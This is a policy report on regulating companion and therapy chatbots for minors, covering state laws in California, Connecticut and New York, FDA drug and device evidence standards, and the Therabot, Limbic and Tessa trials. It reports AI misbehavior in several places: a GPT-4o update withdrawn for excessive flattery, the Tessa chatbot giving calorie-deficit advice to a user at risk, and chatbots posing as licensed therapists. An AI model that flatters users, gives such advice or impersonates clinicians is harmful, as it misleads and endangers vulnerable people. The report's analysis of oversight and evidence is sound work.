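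The ban's fixed end date is harder to justify. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, the ban is meant to allow time for safety regulations to be developed. But the act doesn't order a study, assign an agency to write a standard, or require the legislature to review the evidence before the ban ends. Manufacturers can't get an exemption by proving that a toy is safe, so a company with excellent trial results in 2028 would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. From 1 January 2031, companies could sell these toys without any trial results. Strictly speaking, the act doesn't set a precautionary standard, because the ban ends on that date whatever the evidence shows.

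The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that the ban postpones the safety problem without solving it. That seems right, but postponement has some value. Lawmakers who write rules in 2030 won't face a large Californian industry with millions of toys already in bedrooms. They will also be able to learn from places that allowed the toys, if anyone there collects the evidence.

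Californian researchers may find it hard to collect evidence of safety, because the act forbids manufacture as well as sale and has no exemption for research. A laboratory that built a talking bear to study with children could be breaking the law. An exemption for supervised studies would have had little downside. The legislature could also have kept the ban in force until an agency adopted a safety standard, but a temporary ban would become permanent if the agency never adopted one.

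In May 2026 the bill covered products for anyone under 18, which the Reason Foundation feared would include AI tutors with game-like features. The signed act covers physical products for children under 16. Retailers asked to be liable only when they knew that a toy broke the rule, but the request was not granted. Enforcement depends on lawsuits by people injured by a violation, who can seek their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

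### AB 1064 and Newsom's veto

Newsom had vetoed a different kind of precautionary rule in October 2025. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists them:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
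- offering therapy without direct supervision by a licensed or credentialed professional, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult
- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- maximising engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other behaviors.

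An earlier draft of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, also covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a harmful emotional attachment. A court applying that test would have needed evidence about how chatbots affect children. The final list mostly concerns what the chatbot says or does, so transcripts could supply much of the evidence.

The word "unless" suggests the strong version of the principle, in which the company bears the burden, but it would not have guaranteed that. The company would have judged for itself whether its chatbot qualified, and no agency would have checked before release. The state or a private plaintiff could have sued if they disagreed. American courts ordinarily put the burden of persuasion on the party seeking relief, as *Schaffer v. Weast* shows. Parents who sued would therefore have had to prove what the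 chatbot was capable of, unless the court made an exception and required the company to prove that it qualified.

In his veto message, Newsom called the behaviors "abhorrent" but rejected the bill because its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. He also argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely and how to recognise bias and misinformation in its output, and that they can't learn this if the law keeps them away from it.

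Before the veto, the sponsors had tried to meet the first objection by narrowing the bill to companion chatbots and to what they considered the worst behaviors. They also argued that companies had caused the harm through design choices, such as imitating intimacy to hold children's attention, which implies that companies could design chatbots differently. After the veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) called the decision "deeply disappointing", blamed industry lobbying, and described the bill as requiring companies to meet basic safety standards before offering chatbots to minors. On that view, minors shouldn't have access to a chatbot that can't meet the standards, so a temporary ban would be an intended effect of the bill. Common Sense Media took the same position on ChatGPT in 2026.

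The two sides therefore disagreed about whether companies could comply, and about how much teenagers would lose if they couldn't. Newsom's second reason explains how he could veto this bill and sign the toy ban, since a 15-year-old barred from every general-purpose chatbot loses more than a child without a talking toy. It is unclear how much more, because the veto message cites no evidence that teenagers who use chatbots learn to use them safely.

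Other approaches followed in California. Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure and then paused it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which relies on risk assessments and audits.

### Can a language model pass a capability test?

Precautionary tests work well for some products. American rules ban toys for children under three if a part fits inside a small cylinder, because the child could choke on it. A manufacturer can check this by putting the part in the cylinder.

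No such test exists for what a language model might say. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the system chooses among them. Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely, and a second program can check replies before the user sees them, but neither reduces the chance to zero across all conversations. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, proves a related result for an idealized model. If a behavior has any probability of appearing, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. This may matter for companion chatbots, because teenagers' conversations with them can run for months.

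Testing can't rule out rare failures either. If a chatbot fails in a fraction r of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent test conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So a company that ran 10,000 test conversations without a failure could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. If teenagers had 100,000 conversations a week with the chatbot, that would still allow up to 30 weekly failures. Even this assumes that the tests resemble what teenagers type and that the company doesn't change the model afterwards. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o four days after release because it flattered users too much.

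Every language model is literally capable of the behaviors on the list, so AB 1064 would have been a ban if it had said only "capable". What the bill would have prohibited therefore depends on how "foreseeably" is interpreted.

On a broad reading, the word "foreseeable" changes little. Everyone who works on chatbots knows that they sometimes flatter people or give bad advice, so another failure is foreseeable for any of them. On a narrower reading, a behavior is foreseeable only if a reasonable company, knowing how this chatbot performed in tests and what safeguards it has, would expect it in ordinary use by children. A company could pass that test, which is similar to the question of reasonable care that courts decide all the time. But the bill gave no failure rate below which a behavior stops being foreseeable, and a company deciding whether to admit 14-year-olds would have had to guess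 which reading a court would choose.

The narrower reading puts companies that test thoroughly at a disadvantage. They will find rare failures, which they can then hardly call unforeseeable, while companies that test less will have less evidence against them. Courts could reduce this problem by asking which failures a competent company would have found, so that ignorance of them is no defense.

The items on the list also differ in difficulty. Companies can filter for sexually explicit material, and people broadly agree on what it is. Validation is much less clear. Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. They added that ordinary weight-loss advice could encourage a child who has an eating disorder but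 hasn't mentioned it. In its letter asking for a veto, CCIA (2025) complained of "unreasonable knowledge standards". According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), other critics said that companies and regulators would have to decide what counts as factual.

These opponents had a commercial interest in defeating the bill, and a lawsuit like the one in their Santa example is unlikely. Their point about eating disorders is stronger, because whether advice is harmful can depend on a layer of vulnerability that the company can't see. A bill limited to sexual content, encouragement of suicide and discouraging children from seeking help would have been easier to comply with, but it would still have needed the word "foreseeably" or a stated failure rate.

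### What Connecticut enacted

Connecticut seemed to have revived the capability test in 2026. *Unpacking SB5* (DLA Piper, 2026), an alert from a law firm that advises companies on AI, reported that the state would forbid offering an AI companion to minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" listed harms. The firm's lawyers thought this might amount to a ban on chatbots for under-18s because particular outputs are so hard to prevent. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) gave the same account in September.

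The enacted text, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), instead requires a company that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 to have measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviors. That test doesn't include the words "reasonably foreseeable". The DLA Piper alert also describes rules on synthetic media that a Senate amendment had removed, according to Connecticut OLR's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), so the alert was probably based on the bill before that amendment. The confusion is understandable, because the summary in the official analysis still refers to what a companion is "capable of".

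A company can't make a chatbot incapable of a bad reply, but it can install safeguards as good as everyone else's and document that it did. This means the industry largely sets the level of safety, and if most companies do little, doing little may be enough. The companion provisions don't define "industry standards", and Tobey and colleagues mention several organisations that are still developing voluntary ones. Another draft, Connecticut General Assembly's *SB 5 Amendment* (2026), would have required "reasonable measures", which would have let a court find that the whole industry was doing too little.

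The legislature also relaxed the rule for chatbots that offer mental health services to minors. The draft amendment would have required supervision by a licensed professional and clinical trial data showing that the chatbots were safe and effective. The act instead calls for developers to use "clinical best practices", make someone accountable for harms and disclose the chatbots' limits.

Colorado's law also refers to reasonable measures, and in August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed a list of factors for deciding what counts as one. According to Tobey and colleagues, these include which safeguards were available, how well they work, and whether the company tested and monitored its chatbot, fixed the problems it found and kept records. A company that searched hard for failures would then have evidence in its favor, which would remove much of the incentive to avoid looking.

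### New York's list of unsafe features

New York went further than Connecticut. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text the legislature passed, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. It covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, except narrow business and research tools.

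Besides self-harm and sex, the list covers features that simulate companionship. A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child, offer personal opinions, flatter the child, or ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings. It may not use personal information that the child shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

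A feature counts as unsafe if it generates such outputs "at any point" during an interaction. The law doesn't limit this to foreseeable outputs or make an exception for companies that took reasonable measures. Read literally, it could treat one flattering sentence to one 15-year-old as a violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000. Companies might argue that an isolated slip isn't a "design feature", the law's term, but nobody knows yet whether courts will agree. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

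| Rule | What breaks it | How a company can keep serving minors | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California toy moratorium | Making or selling a toy with a companion chatbot | It can't sell these toys for under-16s before 2031 | People injured by a violation |
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Offering minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of a listed behavior | Make the behavior unforeseeable | The state and private plaintiffs |
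| Connecticut | Offering minors a companion without the required safeguards | Match industry standards and provide tools to manage screen time and settings | Attorney general |
| New York | Providing a listed feature to a minor, or to someone whose age the company hasn't checked | Remove the features | Attorney general |

AB 1064 would have made it unlawful to offer a chatbot that might misbehave, even if it never did. New York's law depends more on what a chatbot produces, which is easier to prove from transcripts. But because no language model is perfectly reliable, even a careful company that admits teenagers will probably break the law occasionally. Careful companies can stay in the market if the attorney general pursues only frequent or serious failures, but they may exclude minors if they expect a penalty for every slip. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, predicted in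 *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that companies would exclude minors under an earlier version of the law.

Some of New York's prohibitions avoid this difficulty. A company can delete a child's conversation history after each session and turn off scheduled messages asking how the child is feeling, and an inspector can check that it has done both, much as a toy maker can test a toy with the choking cylinder. There is no equivalent check for a ban on flattery. A legislature that wants companies to prove safety before admitting children would do better to apply a strict rule to the features companies can switch off, and to set a maximum failure rate or a duty of reasonable care for what the model says.

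New York also treats users as minors by default. A company must withhold the listed features until it has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. Until the attorney general issues more detailed rules, a user's own word is enough to show that they are under 18 but not that they are an adult. Connecticut's duties begin only when a company knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor. New York's approach will cover more of the 14-year-olds who claim to be 18, but adults will have to prove their age or use the version designed for children.

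## Requiring proof of benefit before sale

Legislators in Connecticut and New York wrote their laws to prevent harm, so a support chatbot that helped no one could comply with both. A proof-of-benefit standard would keep it off the market. The most developed example of this standard is American drug law, which Congress built in two steps, each after a disaster.

### From proof of safety to proof of effect

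In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

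The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in 1938. It put the burden of proof on companies, which had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But a company could start selling the drug by default if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

That default nearly allowed thalidomide onto the American market. The American firm Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. The company withdrew the application in March 1962. By then doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected around 10,000 babies worldwide.

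Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments later that year. They ended automatic release, so a company must now wait for the FDA's approval, and they required evidence that the drug works. The evidence requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which did help people sleep but was unsafe. A stubborn reviewer had already stopped it under the 1938 rules. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and exaggerated advertising since 1959, and the scandal won him the votes for a reform he already wanted.

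### What the FDA accepts as evidence

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect claimed on its label. Congress defined this standard mostly by the kind of evidence required, whereas courts define a standard of proof by how convinced the judge must be. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, so doctors' testimonials don't count, however many there are. The FDA long interpreted the plural "investigations" to mean at least two successful trials. An ineffective drug with a 2.5% chance of passing one trial has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. Since 1997, the FDA has also been able to accept a single trial backed by confirmatory evidence.

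A company usually collects the evidence in stages:

- Laboratory and animal tests come first. The company then tells the FDA how it plans to test the drug in people, and it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects.
- In phase 1, researchers give the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
- In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for side effects and early signs that it works. By the FDA's own estimate, only about a third of drugs get past this phase.
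- In phase 3, researchers usually assign several hundred to a few thousand patients at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment.
- Phase 4 covers studies after the drug goes on sale.

Few people usually take a drug while little is known about it, and more take it as evidence accumulates. The FDA makes an exception for some serious diseases, accepting an early sign of benefit and asking for confirmation later. By contrast, a company that updates a popular chatbot can expose millions of people to the change on the first day.

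### Peltzman's objection

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had cost patients more than they saved. American companies introduced about 40 new chemical drugs a year in the decade or so before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to forecast how many would have appeared without the new rules and concluded that the rules explained the fall.

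Losing 24 drugs a year would not hurt patients if all 24 were useless, so Peltzman needed a measure of quality. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with useless drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them. He found little sign of this. He estimated that the net cost to patients was like a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

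Part of the fall has other explanations, since the number of new drugs was already declining before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which didn't yet require proof of effectiveness. Companies got fewer new drugs for their research money in both countries, but the drop was larger in the United States. That suggests the amendments caused some of the fall, as Peltzman argued, but less than the raw figures imply.

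His measure of quality is more doubtful. The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, and the National Academy of Sciences organised expert panels to review them. By 1984 the FDA had reached a final decision on most of the 3,443 products and had found 1,051 ineffective. Many were combinations of older ingredients, so the share among Peltzman's new chemicals may have been lower. Even so, doctors had gone on prescribing hundreds of products that didn't work. Doctors can't easily learn from experience whether a drug works when many patients would have improved without it.

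Peltzman's argument is weaker for therapy chatbots than for, say, painkillers, because a teenager with depression who feels better after a month with a chatbot can't tell whether the chatbot was responsible. But he is still right that nobody hears from the patients who would have benefited from a product that a company decided not to develop.

### How the standard applies to software

If American law treats a therapy chatbot as a medical product, it treats it as a device. The FDA must have "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, and how a company provides this depends on the device's risk. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper, describes three routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective. A new kind of device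 with low to moderate risk can use the De Novo route. In the 510(k) route, the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

A company on the 510(k) route could therefore end up proving similarity instead of benefit. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, told the FDA that this was inappropriate for AI mental health tools and that the other two routes should require randomised trials. However, a company can still run a trial on the 510(k) route. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, reports that a prescription smartphone treatment for schizophrenia took that route with results from a phase 3 trial, though the treatment isn't a conversational AI.

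The FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI product for mental health by any route. Moen, a writer for the app company Veisund, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, as updated on 4 September 2026, and found none for such a product (*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved*, 2026). The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and FDA staff warned in 2025 that the list was not comprehensive. But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorised a generative AI device for any purpose.

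That broader statement is open to dispute. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc in December 2025 that uses a language model to talk to patients and a fixed protocol to make decisions. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised. UpDoc's device supports patients between medical visits, so it wouldn't change the count for mental health. The FDA's claim in the briefing paper that it had authorised no AI device of any kind for mental health uses also needs qualifying, since Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you*, found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the list.

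### A hypothetical chatbot for depression

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence a therapy chatbot should need. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the case the panel considered, a patient with major depression who is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try an app. The app is a large language model that talks like a therapist. Adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy would use it alone at home, with a doctor's prescription.

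The panel doubted that a waiting list would be a good comparison group. People on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, while people with the chatbot get attention and have reason to expect improvement, and either could cause a difference between the groups. FDA staff prefer a sham, because patients in mental health trials often improve on a placebo. A sham app should look the same as the real one, take as much of the user's time and differ only in leaving out the therapy. A sham chatbot might chat pleasantly about the user's day.

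A sham trial only tests whether the therapy chatbot helps more than a pleasant chatbot, though. If both helped equally, the therapy chatbot would fail, even though either might be better than nothing for someone who refuses to see a therapist. A trial with three groups (therapy chatbot, sham and no chatbot) would measure the therapy chatbot's benefit over the sham and each chatbot's benefit over nothing, but it would need more patients.

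The panel also wanted researchers to exclude as few people as possible and to measure more than symptom questionnaire scores. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the panel asked for measures of patients' ability to function in daily life, patients' own reports, and how often the chatbot misses safety events such as signs of suicidal intent. Testing would begin with clinicians watching and proceed in steps.

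It is difficult to measure how often a chatbot misses signs of suicide, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of crises in a trial, not the number of participants. Suppose 1,000 people join a trial and 50 of them have a suicidal crisis while using the chatbot. If it recognises all 50, the company can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 6% of crises. If the researchers had excluded everyone with suicidal thoughts, there might have been only two crises, and recognising both would be almost no evidence that the chatbot is reliable. Researchers have good reasons to exclude such people from trials of an untested treatment. They can reduce the conflict between protecting these people and testing the chatbot by running simulated crises first, then including them while clinicians read the conversations.

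The FDA then asked the panel about versions with less clinical supervision. The panel would consider sale without a prescription to people with diagnosed depression only for mild cases, and wanted evidence that the chatbot worked as well as it did under supervision. Members were more worried about a version that diagnosed depression by itself, because a clinician first has to rule out other causes and assess the risk of suicide. They were most worried about one that diagnosed and treated several conditions, which is the closest to how people already use general chatbots.

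For patients aged 21 and under, the panel called for large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, devices designed for each age group, and continuous oversight by clinicians. Members had "strong discomfort" with any version that young people could get without a prescription or that worked autonomously. They acknowledged that some teenagers can't reach a therapist, or have parents who object to one. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought children and adolescents should not use autonomous AI therapy until it had proved safe and effective in adults.

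None of this binds the FDA. The agency lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as "under construction" and gives no date.

### What the Therabot trial showed

One speaker at the meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, had already tested a generative therapy chatbot called Therabot. His team first trained models on support forum posts and therapy transcripts, but those models gave unsafe or useless replies. To train Therabot, the team had experts write example conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

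*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. It excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. The trial randomly assigned 106 people to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. The table shows the average change in scores over those four weeks for participants with each problem. Larger falls mean more improvement.

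| Problem | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | 2.19 |
| Weight concerns | −9.83 | −1.66 | 8.17 |

The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, so a difference of 3.5 points is noticeable. Four weeks after the treatment period, the Therabot group still had better results on all three measures. The standardized effects ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, which researchers usually call medium to large.

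Dartmouth's announcement reported that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users. That figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved more than 40% as much without it. Since the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it can't show how much of the remaining 3.5-point drop in symptom scores came from the therapy rather than from having something attentive to talk to.

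Staff also read every message in close to real time. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. At that rate, roughly one intervention for every four users, a company with a million users would have to intervene about 264,000 times over a similar period. The trial therefore tested Therabot with staff supervision, and a company that sold it without that supervision would need new evidence.

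An earlier, larger trial used a tougher comparison. Researchers at Limbic, a British company that makes AI therapy tools, assigned 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to its chatbot or to digital workbooks for six weeks. *AI-Enabled Conversational Agent Increases Engagement With Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (McFadyen et al., 2024) reports that people used the chatbot more often and for longer than the workbooks, but that overall, symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups. Heavy use therefore isn't proof of benefit, though the chatbot could still reach people who would abandon a workbook.

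At the FDA's meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. That seems to understate the evidence for Therabot, which did better than no treatment in a randomised trial. But the trial falls well short of what the panel wanted, because it was small and short, used a waiting list as its control, included no 14-year-olds, and left out many of the people most likely to be harmed.

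A company can at least limit its product to the kinds of people it has evidence for. Limbic now treats American patients under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, and according to Innolitics, Limbic's clinicians supervise every patient and can take over from the chatbot. Limbic doesn't accept people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. These restrictions make the product safer to study, but the pilot will produce little evidence about how the chatbot affects the people it excludes.

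### Tessa and the problem of updates

Even a good trial supports only the version it tested. The early version of Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, gave replies that experts had written in advance. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) reports a trial of this version with 700 women at high risk. Concerns about weight and body shape fell more among women who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it lasted six months.

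The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered the chatbot Tessa on its website. In May 2023, while the charity was closing its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories, aim for a daily calorie deficit and lose one to two pounds a week. This advice is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down within days. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature the year before that used generative AI to answer questions. The charity said it hadn't known about the change.

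The women in Tessa's trial received scripted replies, so the trial provided no evidence about the new ones, even though Tessa's name and purpose hadn't changed. A drug company that replaced the active ingredient in a pill couldn't rely on trials of the old pill. Software companies often replace the equivalent of the active ingredient, and sometimes another company does it for them by updating the language model the product runs on.

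Requiring a new trial for every update would leave patients with old models that may be worse. The FDA's main alternative is the predetermined change control plan, in which the company states before approval what it may change and how it will test each change. Jacobson thinks developers should run the ongoing tests and the FDA should audit their methods. Earlier in the same meeting, Zuckerman warned that constantly changing systems are almost impossible to evaluate, especially for an agency as short of resources as the FDA.

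How much new evidence a change requires depends on the kind of change. New wording for a scripted reply needs a careful review, but a switch from scripts to generated text gives every user untested replies and seems to call for at least a new safety study. Finding Tessa's failure would not have required a trial, since anyone who asked the new version for help losing weight might have seen it.

### Examining a chatbot like a clinician

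In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA proposed a way to organise such tests. The proposal combines a grid for judging risk with a set of examinations modelled on how doctors qualify.

One axis of the grid is the consequence of relying on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, lists four positions on the second axis. The chatbot examples in this table are illustrations added for this report.

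| What the software does | What a support chatbot might do |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Explains the symptoms of depression |
| Gives information that directs action | Urges the user to go to an emergency department |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Diagnoses depression and starts treatment, with a clinician checking |
| Acts autonomously | Does the same with nobody checking |

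Risk rises with the seriousness of the medical decision and with how independently the software acts. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting a powerful clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even if the software acts equally independently in both cases. Software that only gives advice can still be high-risk if the advice is about insulin doses. FDA officials may also rate software for patients as riskier than software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

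A chatbot is hard to classify because a conversation can move from general information to medical advice. It might start by explaining what depression is and, an hour later, tell a 14-year-old whether to stop taking medication. The FDA would assess how realistic conversations develop, and a directive reply would not count as information just because it included "talk to your doctor."

The examinations start with benchmarks, which are standard tests that a company can run many times without patients. Innolitics describes ten areas, and the FDA would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk. Several suit a therapy chatbot well:

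- whether it recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, without sending everyone to hospital
- whether it stays within its role when a user pressures or manipulates it, without refusing reasonable requests
- whether it admits uncertainty
- whether it works as well in long conversations as in short ones, and for people with different dialects and reading levels.

The company would test the finished product, not just the underlying model, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could run the chatbot on past patients' messages, run it alongside real care while hiding its replies, have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or study patients over time, sometimes in a randomised trial. The FDA says that not every device would need a study that follows patients over time.

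Only that last kind measures whether patients get better. The others measure whether the chatbot behaves like a competent clinician, so a company that relied on them alone would not have shown that it helps patients. Accepting competence as evidence has some logic, since licensing boards judge therapists by exams and supervised practice rather than randomised trials. But researchers have tested the therapies themselves in trials with human therapists, and nobody yet knows whether those results carry over to a machine using the same techniques. The Limbic result gives a reason to doubt that fluent conversation adds much to the symptom relief people get from a workbook. For a chatbot that treats depression, benchmarks look like a good way to decide whether a trial is safe to start and whether an update needs another one, but they are a poor replacement for the first trial.

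The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favors this approach. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software months before launch and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches problems that nobody could have predicted. The firm sells services to these companies, but the Tessa case supports its point that a premarket study covers only one version.

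Abrams objected to this approach at the 2025 meeting. He said the FDA too often approves products first and looks into problems later, and that companies might use its approval as a defense when injured patients sue. Monitoring can reveal that a chatbot has begun giving dangerous advice, but without a comparison group it can't easily show that the chatbot helps, since many depressed people improve anyway. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, it would do better to relax its requirements on rare harms, which take large numbers of users to detect, than those on benefit.

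Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, doubts that much will change. Her *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that existing FDA guidance already allows data gathered after sale to fill some gaps, but that in the firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the grid but, like Peltzman, warned of delay, saying that badly calibrated rules could hold up patients' access to useful tools.

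The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force for now. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require or which software counts as a device.

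### Chatbots that claim nothing

Whether a company needs authorisation to sell software depends largely on whether the software counts as a medical device. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, among other medical purposes. The FDA infers this intention from what the company says and how it designs and distributes the product. A company therefore needs authorisation to sell a chatbot "to treat depression", but not to sell a general assistant, even if millions of people tell it about their depression.

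Ami Bhatt, who chaired the 2025 meeting, opened it by telling the panel that it would not discuss widely available AI tools. The experts spent the day on the evidence that a hypothetical prescription chatbot would need. Meanwhile, adolescents were asking ChatGPT for mental health advice with no prescription, no trial and nobody reading the messages. MedTech Dive reported that such commercial chatbots don't currently fall within the FDA's remit. Wellness apps that avoid medical claims also mostly escape review.

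Drug law has a similar but much smaller gap. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for another without proof that it works for that disease. But the drug must still have passed trials for at least one use, and a doctor must prescribe it, whereas a general chatbot has passed no medical trials and people use it directly.

The gap also rewards companies for not stating a medical purpose. A firm that says its chatbot is for depression has to pay for trials and wait, while a firm that makes no such claim can reach the same patients immediately. Woebot Health, which made a largely scripted therapy chatbot with about 1.5 million users over its lifetime, closed the app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. People who had relied on Woebot could still use ChatGPT, so the requirement to prove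 benefit removed a cautious product while leaving an untested one available.

Some speakers at the 2025 meeting wanted the FDA to consider more than a product's claims. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young people with chronic conditions, asked the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices because they already serve as mental health support. Zuckerman argued that the line between wellness and treatment fails because a vulnerable user can move from a mild problem to a crisis in the same app. The definition of intended use might allow this broader approach, since it covers design and distribution as well as advertising. William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the panel that some chatbots introduce themselves as licensed therapists, which is a fairly easy case under that definition.

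Proof of benefit is harder to require for ChatGPT. If the requirement covered every use a company could foresee, OpenAI would need trials for depression, insomnia, back pain and everything else people ask about, and would probably make the chatbot refuse to discuss them. A narrower rule could apply when a company's own records show that many people return repeatedly for emotional support. The company would then have to test that use, but could keep selling the product for other uses. The rule would also have to require companies to check their records, because otherwise they would have a reason not to.

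## Allowing a product until harm is shown

A general chatbot that makes no medical claims doesn't need FDA approval, so a company can usually offer it to 14-year-olds until somebody shows that it hurts them. Much American consumer software reaches the market under this permissive-until-harm standard, and some scholars think most new technology should too.

### Permissionless innovation

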